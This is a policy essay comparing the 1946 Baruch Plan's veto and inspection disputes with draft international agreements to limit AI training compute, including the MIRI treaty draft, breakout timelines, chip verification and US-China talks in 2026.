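Some campaigners treat the Baruch Plan as a model for governing AI. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) called for a federal world organisation to manage the dangers of AI and share its benefits. His coalition is small and has relied mostly on volunteers. He lists better-known people who have mentioned the plan with approval, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, but none of them is a member. Their support is fairly thin. Bengio, for example, called the plan "an important avenue to explore" in a podcast. The coalition has since held a round table in Washington and moved on to private consultations about a treaty led by the United States and China.

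Researchers more often treat 1946 as a warning. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. Some writers revive the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Others conclude from the Soviet refusal that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives writers a developed vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, can show what is unlikely to work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

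The objections she collects are substantial. Unlike a bomb, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. It is hard to detect because it is digital, and private companies build most of it. People also disagree about how dangerous it is, while few doubted the bomb's danger after Hiroshima. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI's strategic value increases by degrees, whereas a country either has a bomb or does not.

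If AI's value increases by degrees, a breach may never look as flagrant as troops occupying a plutonium plant, and governments will find it harder to agree that it is time to respond. But private ownership of AI may make some breaches easier to punish.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style control may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The most advanced systems come closest to this description. Developers train them by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. Draft agreements therefore limit compute, meaning the chips and computing time that training requires.

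None of these drafts comes from a government. They show what their authors think would work, but how Washington or Beijing would respond is conjecture.

### Reporting a breach to the Security Council

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), one of the earlier drafts, would ban any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁴ calculations. Each government would regulate developers on its territory, declare the locations of its large concentrations of chips, and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. Members would settle disputes by negotiation. The treaty leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks and has no voting rule or penalties of its own.

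A complaint against the United States or China would therefore go to the Security Council, where the accused could block any sanction. The Council now has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act, but the five permanent members still have the veto they had in 1946. This is roughly the arrangement Gromyko defended. The Council could punish a country that none of the five protects, but a complaint against either of the leading AI powers would produce little more than a public accusation.

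### A new council with majority voting

The second option is to create a new body and give nobody a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes this approach. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The draft acknowledges in its introduction that its authors are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

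Article III in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give each member of an executive council one vote. A majority could approve a "challenge inspection" of a site where someone suspects a violation, so the council could send inspectors into the United States or China over that government's objection.

The United States and China would probably both refuse to give up their vetoes over punishment, though each one's decision would depend on how it expected the votes to fall. The Soviet Union could count on one other vote at most, so it had good reason to refuse. Votes on an AI council might be harder to predict, because many countries trade heavily with China and rely on the United States for defence, or the reverse. A government unsure of its majority would have less to fear from losing its veto than the Soviet Union had, but also less reason to give it up than Baruch had.

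Weighting the votes would do little to change this. Rufo Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes initially weighting votes in the treaty-writing assembly by population and GDP. If an enforcement body gave the two equal weight, the United States and China would each have roughly a sixth of the votes, so either could still be outvoted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which both the United States and China belong, is a contrary precedent. It also provides for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop them. The accused government has no part in that vote, so both countries have already agreed, in one treaty, to inspections they cannot veto. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and letting inspectors into a chemical plant is a smaller concession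 than giving others a right to punish.

### Two governments that must agree

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, chose a different rule for a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, and every positive decision would need the support of both. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this rule. The researchers say they chose it because no AI agreement can work without the two countries.

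Their treaty, like Miotti's, would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Owners would keep their chips but have to house all but the smallest groups in monitored buildings.

Suppose the United States suspects that China is running a banned project at an undeclared site.

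1. **Complaint.** The United States notifies China, the Council and the head of the agreement's technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
2. **Inspection.** If the answer is unsatisfactory, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection. The Council must approve it by consensus, so China would have to vote for an inspection of itself.
3. **Access.** If China agrees, it must open the site within 24 hours, to inspectors whom both governments have approved.
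4. **Verdict.** The Council decides whether there was a violation. If it finds one, it can order closer monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The general rule of consensus appears to apply here too, so China could block the finding.

China could stop the process at the second or fourth step, and so could the United States if the positions were reversed. This protects a suspected violator more than the Soviet Union was publicly demanding by early 1947, when it had accepted that control and inspection bodies should make some decisions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its rule on this point.

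The loss is smaller than it looks, because each government would also have its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. An American president would probably know enough to reach a conclusion without a Council verdict. But the president would lack a decision that bound other countries, which was the main thing Baruch's clause would have added.

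A veto can also let one country restrain another. Because inspectors from both countries must approve the larger permitted runs, each government could block the other's before they started. The technical body could order an approved run to pause if the system began to show worrying abilities, but either government could veto that order, even for a run by one of its own companies.

### Acting without a vote

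Scher and colleagues provide a right to act first in cases a veto would block. Any member with "credible evidence" that a state or other group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement could take what they call protective actions, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would have to try other means first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

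In July 1946 the American delegation similarly proposed that the treaty count preparations for an atomic attack as an armed attack. Scher and colleagues also invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Their version is legally weakest against countries that never joined, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it.

A right to act without a vote makes it easier for governments to attack on a pretext. To limit this risk, the proposed agreement sets a measurable trigger, under which unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. That is clearer than Baruch's offence of wilful interference. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system released in 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train as the limit allows. A government looking for an excuse could therefore treat an unapproved copy of an existing product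 as a threat to humanity. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

Acheson's objection also applies, because permission to use force does not make a government willing to use it. The authors' examples of forcible action are the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea had already tested one when the Security Council imposed sanctions on it in 2006, and the authors acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop its programme.

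An AI agreement would leave the United States and China with their nuclear weapons, so attacking a Chinese data centre to enforce it would risk nuclear war. In this respect enforcement would be harder than under a completed Baruch Plan, because the United States would have disposed of its atomic bombs once the controls were working, and no other country could lawfully have had any.

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hatz describes one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Each power would know that the other could sabotage its data centres, so neither would race to build superintelligence. A cyberattack is easier to deny than an air strike and less likely to start a war, which makes it a more believable threat. But it would have to work at short notice against a well-defended site, and nobody has tested whether it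 can.

| Arrangement | Who finds a breach | What vote it takes | What can follow | Could the US or China block action against itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti: Security Council | Each government, by monitoring and reporting | Nine of fifteen, with no veto cast | Whatever the Council decides | Yes |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: elected council | Inspectors, once the council sends them | A majority for a challenge inspection | Inspection of the site | Not the inspection |
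| Scher and colleagues: Executive Council | The technical body, intelligence services, whistleblowers | American and Chinese consent | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, a call for force | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues: protective actions | Any member, on its own judgement | None | Cyberattack, seizure, military strikes | Only by deterring the attacker |

### How long from a breach to danger?

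Baruch argued that a veto was intolerable because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. Breaking out of an AI agreement could take much less time, but nobody knows how much less, and Scher and colleagues give no figure. They concede that a country might break out before others could stop it if the chips still exist, whereas a new attempt might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. Their design keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they say they are "optimistic" that inspections and political will would be enough. Because they want a halt, they have a motive to stress how fast AI might become dangerous, but their concession about breakout is more believable because it counts against their own design.

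They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. More chips would shorten the time in proportion, if they worked together as efficiently.

| Calculations needed | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the legal limit) | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 3 years | 4 months |

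A country that expelled the inspectors from a large data centre could therefore break the limit the same day. Doing so would not make the country dangerous, since between 50 and 100 systems had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. The limit is deliberately low because nobody can say how much training a dangerous system would need. The larger figures in the table are only illustrations.

The complaints procedure would take at least six days, five for an explanation and one for access, even if the Council decided instantly. In that time, 100,000 chips could do about fifty times the permitted number of calculations, but if a dangerous system needed 10²⁷ calculations, the run would be only about five per cent complete. The procedure could therefore be fast enough or far too slow, depending on how many calculations a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows.

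The time would probably also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite research that better methods have cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite a similar rate, a tenfold fall every two years. If secret research kept up that pace for two years, a four-month run would take about two weeks. The agreement would ban such research, but a few people with ordinary computers are harder to find than a data centre. AI that could do AI research might speed up progress further, though estimates of how much are forecasts. A hidden project might be nearly finished before anyone noticed it, which would leave almost no time.

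None of this shows that ending the veto would help. A vote can be quick, and a shorter warning makes it more important to agree on the response beforehand. The fastest response would be technical. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the idea that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. Another possibility is a chip that stops working unless several governments keep renewing its licence.

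Acheson thought that no sanction against a state could be automatic. A switch that disables AI chips, or a chip licence that expires, would come close. But it would let one government stop the other's work, whereas a veto in the Security Council only lets a government block its own punishment. Each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in a dispute over, say, Taiwan, and hidden chips might have no switch. Secure chip controls are not ready either, and by one estimate would take two to five years to develop.

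### When the violator is a company

In 1946 the American government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the feared violator was another government. Today a breach could start with a company that exceeds an AI agreement's limit to get ahead of its competitors. Its home government could then shut the project down, fine the company and prosecute its managers without a vote by any international body, so no veto would arise.

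Both drafts rely on national governments to enforce the rules on their own developers. Miotti makes each state responsible for regulating them. Scher and colleagues would require every member to set up an agency that can punish companies and researchers. A government that discovered an illegal training run would have to stop it and report it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval. Precedents include the 1998 US law that made American companies obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, most of whom would presumably be deterred by the threat of losing their jobs or going to prison.

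For enforcement, AI is closer to the opium trade, Acheson's example, than to atomic energy, because governments can punish the people who break the rules. Private ownership of AI, one of the main objections to the nuclear comparison, therefore makes ordinary enforcement easier than it was in 1946.

Domestic punishment helps only while the home government wants the rules to work. A government that regards its leading AI company as a national asset might impose a trivial fine or ignore the breach. The other side would probably suspect that the company had acted on orders, and it might be impossible to prove otherwise. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, whether it had done so would not matter legally, because each state promises to prevent violations on its territory, whoever commits them. But a complaint that China had failed to stop a Chinese company would go to the Executive Council, where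 China has a veto. Domestic punishment could deal with a company that cheats its own government, and perhaps with most breaches, but not with a secret state programme, which is the case that most resembles 1946.

### Countries without a vote

The dispute over the veto seems most likely to recur between the two leading powers, the United States and China, and everyone else. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, those two could amend the agreement, order inspections in other countries and call for sanctions against them. Russia, France and Britain would keep their vetoes in the Security Council but have none in the Executive Council, where India and Japan would have no vote at all. Each of these countries would be asked to accept a body that could punish it over its objection. The Soviet Union refused to accept such a body, even though it would have had a seat on it.

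The authors allow for more members later, and they expect the permanent members of the Security Council to join only if the terms suit them. Guerreschi predicts that other states will refuse to obey strict bans they did not help write. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* likewise argues that the main lesson of the Baruch Plan is that countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would be in humanity's interest.

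These countries would have less power to refuse than the Soviet Union had, because it was building its own bomb, while Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest competitor to the United States and China is a couple of years behind. The agreement they propose would also deny AI chips to any country that stayed out. The two leading powers could impose that penalty through export controls, without United Nations approval, and it would hurt most countries because few can make advanced chips.

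## Would an AI agreement meet the same dispute over who gives up what first?

An AI agreement would probably meet the same dispute, though the two sides would start from more equal positions. In 1946 only the United States had bombs to give up, whereas today the United States and China both train advanced AI and could stop on the same day. But neither could check that the other had stopped without learning secrets, and that disclosure would be irreversible. The American lead may also be short enough to disappear while inspectors were still setting up. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about the risks of AI but had not agreed to limit its development.

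### What each side could take back

If the Baruch Plan had collapsed halfway, the United States could have gone on making bombs, but international surveyors would still have known where the Soviet Union's uranium was. An AI agreement would also ask for both reversible and irreversible concessions, since a country can usually resume an activity it has stopped but cannot take back a secret it has revealed.

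The most valuable secrets include an AI system's weights, the numbers its developer sets during training that determine how it behaves. They fit in a computer file, and whoever copies the file has the system without paying to train it. If a government showed a rival its weights, it could never be sure of getting back every copy, and if it promised to delete them, it could not prove that it had kept none.

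| Concession | What happens if the agreement fails | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs | Developers restart them on the same chips | Time, and any staff who have left |
| Take a system out of public use | The owner switches it on again, if it kept the weights | Income during the halt |
| Move chips into monitored buildings at home | The government sends the inspectors away and keeps the chips | Secrecy about how many chips it has and where |
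| Destroy chips or send them abroad | The country has to make or buy new ones | Possibly years of computing capacity |
| Halt research | Researchers go back to work | Time |
| Share research methods | The rival goes on using them | The advantage they gave |
| Hand over weights | The rival keeps a copy | The advantage the system gave |

Some AI systems can no longer be recalled. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of November 2025 would limit training to 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1 took well over that, and they estimate that gpt-oss-120B, made by the American company OpenAI, took about five times the limit. Both developers published the weights, so anyone who downloaded them can keep running the systems whatever governments sign.

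The draft would also deliberately make one reversible step irreversible. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to destroy its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or move them outside its territory to a place the Executive Council approved. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They include it because a country that left with its chips could start racing the next day, and others might follow.

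In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report reassured American readers that the plants would still be on American soil if the plan broke down. A government that joined the AI agreement would have no such reassurance. The clause might therefore put off a country that was unsure about joining. It would also do little to hold one that was determined to leave, because that country could keep its chips unless the others were willing to bomb them. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which members would place important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew. That would be harder to evade, but members would have to make their largest concession at the start.

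### A lead of months

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The American lead in AI is probably much shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate was rough and is now a year old. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said after the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

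The gap in chips may be wider than the gap in finished AI systems. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American restrictions on chip sales, so he had a reason to describe the gap as large. If he was right, the United States is months ahead in finished systems and years ahead in the chips used to make better ones, and an agreement could preserve either lead or both.

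A short lead should make the final terms easier to accept. Giving up a six-month lead is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a monopoly, and a rival that is six months behind has less to resent.

But a short lead makes the transition more dangerous. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries promise to stop large training runs, and inspectors need a year to tell whether anyone is cheating. If China secretly carries on at its normal pace, it will be six months ahead when the inspectors find out. If the United States had started four years ahead, it would still be three years ahead. China has the reverse worry. If the Americans cheated, China would end the year eighteen months behind instead of six. These figures assume that progress is steady and that a secret project moves as fast as an open one, which is unlikely, but they show why the length of a stage matters so much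 more than it did in 1946, since the leader can safely wait for proof only as long as its lead lasts.

Hatz describes a study by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that modelled technology races by combining features of nuclear arms races and patent races. They found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Although they studied races rather than treaties, the finding may apply to an AI agreement, because a halt that neither side can check is still partly a race.

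McGuire thought the closeness of the competition complicated any talks on cooperation. A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a freeze while it is behind. Stalin was in a similar position in 1946, since he could expect to have his own bomb within a few years.

### Terms that fix a lead in place

*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, discusses the Soviet rejection. According to Hatz's summary, the paper argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and draws the general lesson that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

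The training limit in the 2025 draft could draw this objection. People could go on using existing AI systems, including those that took more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. If American companies had the best systems when the agreement took effect, they could keep them without having to share them, and no Chinese company could lawfully train an equal. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the United States would keep its better systems but give up the means of staying ahead. Each government could therefore sincerely believe that it was making the larger sacrifice. American and Soviet officials disagreed in much the same way about the Baruch Plan.

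Negotiators could reduce the imbalance by guaranteeing Chinese users access to American systems, but China would then depend on a supplier that might cut it off. They could instead let China train one system to the American level, under inspection, before the freeze began. That would be fairer, but the agreement would have to permit some of the dangerous training it was meant to prevent.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they argue became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

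The contrast is only partial, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved the lead of the five countries it allowed to keep nuclear weapons. The two superpowers accepted rough equality with each other, and most other countries accepted a lower rank in return for protection or help with civilian nuclear power. So rivals who expect to catch up are the ones who will refuse an agreement that prevents it. A small country with no hope of leading in AI may therefore be more willing than China to accept the draft by Scher and colleagues.

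The history of 1946 is also weaker evidence for the argument than it appears, since Stalin would probably have refused fairer terms too. The argument is convincing mainly because it is hard to see why any government only months behind would agree to permanent second place.

The United States and China may already be close enough to equal for the kind of bargain that Boudreaux and colleagues describe, but they do not share a fear of AI like the superpowers' fear of nuclear war. After 1949 each superpower could picture what such a war would do to its own cities. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

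### What inspectors would learn first

In 1946, an inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet factories to bomb. An AI agreement that began by counting chips would raise the same difficulty. The count would not stop companies from training models, but each government would learn from it where the other's data centres were and how powerful they were. Those sites would be the obvious targets for the sabotage and air strikes that Scher and colleagues want to permit against violators.

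China might have more to lose from the count itself. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and American officials can only estimate how well the restrictions work. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, because they were building up their own supply. A full count would show Washington how large that supply was. Henry Wallace made a similar point to Truman about uranium, saying that by disclosing its supplies Moscow would be showing one of its only two cards.

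American companies would have more to fear from visits to their buildings. Much of a six-month lead is probably know-how, such as how to connect tens of thousands of chips and keep a long training run from failing. A skilled visitor might pick some of it up. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

Inspectors could still learn a good deal without reading any code or weights. They could work out how many chips a country had by comparing the data centres it declared with the sales records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and by looking for unexplained use of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might need to see only samples of the sales records. Inside a building, an inspector would know at once from the racks and cooling equipment whether it was a data centre. Most large data centres are commercial buildings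 that need a great deal of power, so visiting them would reveal less than visiting a secret Soviet plant would have, though this would not hold for hidden or military sites.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Training a large system uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while running a finished system usually takes far fewer. An instrument that measured the traffic between chips without reading it might therefore detect a large training run. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could distinguish training from running a finished system. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until these devices exist. The most intrusive method would come first, when the two governments trusted each other least. Developing the devices before an agreement would make the first stage less intrusive, and either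 government could fund that research without waiting for the other.

The agreement's technical body would test a system's capabilities in the body's own buildings or in monitored data centres. Governments might receive a summary of the results, but they would not get access to a system that someone else had trained unless the owner agreed.

Nobody has as good a way to check a ban on research as they do to check limits on chips. Chips are bulky and expensive, while a better training method can fit in a short document or one person's memory. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, but people may be less willing to talk in a country that punishes leaks harshly.

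Researchers disagree about how serious these gaps are. According to Hatz, Baker (2023) argued that the difficulties might be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control, provided they focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) also thought hardware gave governments their best means of control, but noted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that published model weights could undermine any system based on hardware. Inspectors could probably count the chips in declared data centres quite soon, but it would take much longer to be confident that nobody was breaking the agreement.

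### Six stages without dates

Scher and colleagues set out one possible path to their agreement, in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Both countries start tracking chips and studying how to verify limits.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential systems are for, what they can do, what hardware they run on, and where its data centres are. It keeps weights and algorithms to itself. Each gives notice before major training runs.
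3. The two governments lead negotiations on the ban and the chip controls, and test ways of checking how chips are being used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including the limit on training, the monitoring of chips and the restrictions on research.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it.

This order avoids some of the problems of 1946. At the second stage, both governments would reveal the same kinds of facts at the same time, while holding back the secrets that would help a rival most. The ban and the controls would start together, after the inspection methods had been tested. Gromyko wanted the ban before anyone had designed the inspections, and Baruch wanted the inspections working before the United States gave up its bombs.

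But each government would have to disclose its data centres before the other had accepted any limit on training. If the talks failed at the third stage, both would have revealed secrets without securing any limit on the other's training. The damage would be more evenly shared than in 1946, though a government would disagree if it suspected the other of not disclosing a military data centre.

The plan has no dates and no test for when a stage is complete. Baruch's plan had the same weakness, but it is easier to excuse here because Scher and colleagues call their stages a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend them. It is also unclear when the ban would end. Under the 2025 draft, governments would have to decide when superintelligence was safe to build, which could take decades, and either Washington or Beijing could block a change to the rules. If American companies still had the better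 systems, China might suspect the United States of prolonging the ban to protect those companies.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry also put the next round of talks in November and mentioned a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody could control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments. A Chinese spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

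Even the incident channel, the most practical of these ideas, requires some disclosure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought the channel would last only if the governments protected sensitive information. A warning that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese network would help China respond, but Beijing would also learn something about how American systems fail. This seems tolerable as a first exchange because each report would reveal little and either side could stop reporting.

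On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the summit the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

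The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no AI should launch a major military operation on its own. He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. According to VOA, the written statements from the meeting did not include the agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. The AsiaOne and VOA accounts of the meeting did not mention a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

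These results correspond to parts of the first two stages that Scher and colleagues describe. The understanding on military AI resembles their opening declaration, and the incident channel their secure lines of communication. McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese systems. A Chinese official could easily have compared this with Groves's attempt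 to buy up the world's uranium while Baruch was offering to share control of it.

Some American laboratories also called during 2026 for developers to slow down, or pace, their work. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of superintelligence and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, cited the essay in calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump's opposition to global rules makes such a ban unlikely while he is president, though it does not rule out a narrower deal with China.

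A laboratory that slows down makes a concession it can easily reverse, but it cannot make a Chinese competitor slow down too. If every leading American laboratory slowed down without an agreement, the United States would be giving up its lead before China had offered anything, which is roughly what Vannevar Bush and Dean Acheson wanted to avoid in 1946. Calls for a pause would be more useful in a negotiation if the government presented a pause as something it could offer in exchange for Chinese concessions.

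Personal goodwill between leaders is a poor basis for an AI agreement whose stages might take years. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A country that made its concessions early would have to rely on the other country's next leader to make concessions in return.

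### A ban without inspectors

If the two governments followed Gromyko's sequence, they would ban large training runs at once and leave inspection for later. They would give up less than the United States would have in 1946, because both would have runs to stop, neither would have to destroy anything, and both could start again within days.

A ban on training would be even harder to check from outside than a ban on bombs. The United States detected the Soviet test of 1949 from traces in the air beyond Soviet territory. A training run leaves no such trace, and it can take place in the same building, on the same chips, as the lawful work of answering customers' questions. A satellite could confirm that a data centre was using power, but not what for. Intelligence services might learn of a large secret project from someone who worked on it, and in the United States reporters might too.

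The understanding on military AI is already a promise of this kind. If an American or Chinese drone attacked a ship, the other government could not reliably tell whether an officer had made the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The promise may still be worth having, since commanders on both sides have their own reasons to stay in control of their weapons. The leading AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep training, so an unverified ban on training would be harder to sustain.

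An expiry date would make a ban less risky. If the ban lapsed after three months unless inspections had begun, the United States could lose at most half of a six-month lead to a Chinese violation, by the same rough arithmetic as before. Gromyko's ban had no expiry date, which was one of the main objections to it.

### Inspectors before a ban

Baruch's sequence would let the two governments build a reliable inspection system first and accept limits on AI only once it worked. Each could then be more confident that the other would be caught cheating. But inspection would take time to set up, and developers would keep improving their AI systems in the meantime.

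That delay could weaken the limit. If training methods keep improving about threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁴ calculations after two years would achieve as much as a run nine times larger at the start. The limit would then permit new systems more capable than DeepSeek-R1, which is over the limit today. Negotiators could lower the limit to compensate, but smaller runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide. Baruch's delegation faced a milder version of the problem, because the American stockpile grew during the talks but each bomb remained as easy to count.

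China would have the same complaint as Gromyko. It would have opened its data centres and revealed how many chips it had, while American companies could still train models and Washington could still decide that the inspections were not good enough.

### Stopping and counting together

The least risky first step would probably be for both governments to stop the largest training runs for three months while inspectors made a first count of the chips at declared data centres. The halt would lapse if either side kept the inspectors out. If this failed, each country would have lost three months of training and some secrecy about its chips, but no weights or research methods. The inspectors would not have found hidden sites by then, so a further halt would have to depend on a wider search. This plan is close to Vyshinsky's 1948 proposal to introduce a ban and controls simultaneously, but with a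 fixed period instead of his vague promise.

The United States could also license more advanced chips, a few thousand at a time, for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors. At each step, China would gain computing power and the United States would gain information, so both sides would make concessions that were hard or impossible to reverse. Chinese officials have called for dialogue and a role for the United Nations, but this does not show whether they would let American inspectors into a data centre. Such an offer would help to find out. In November 2026 the Trump administration was instead restricting China's access to chips, and Bessent said on television that it had also curtailed remote access.
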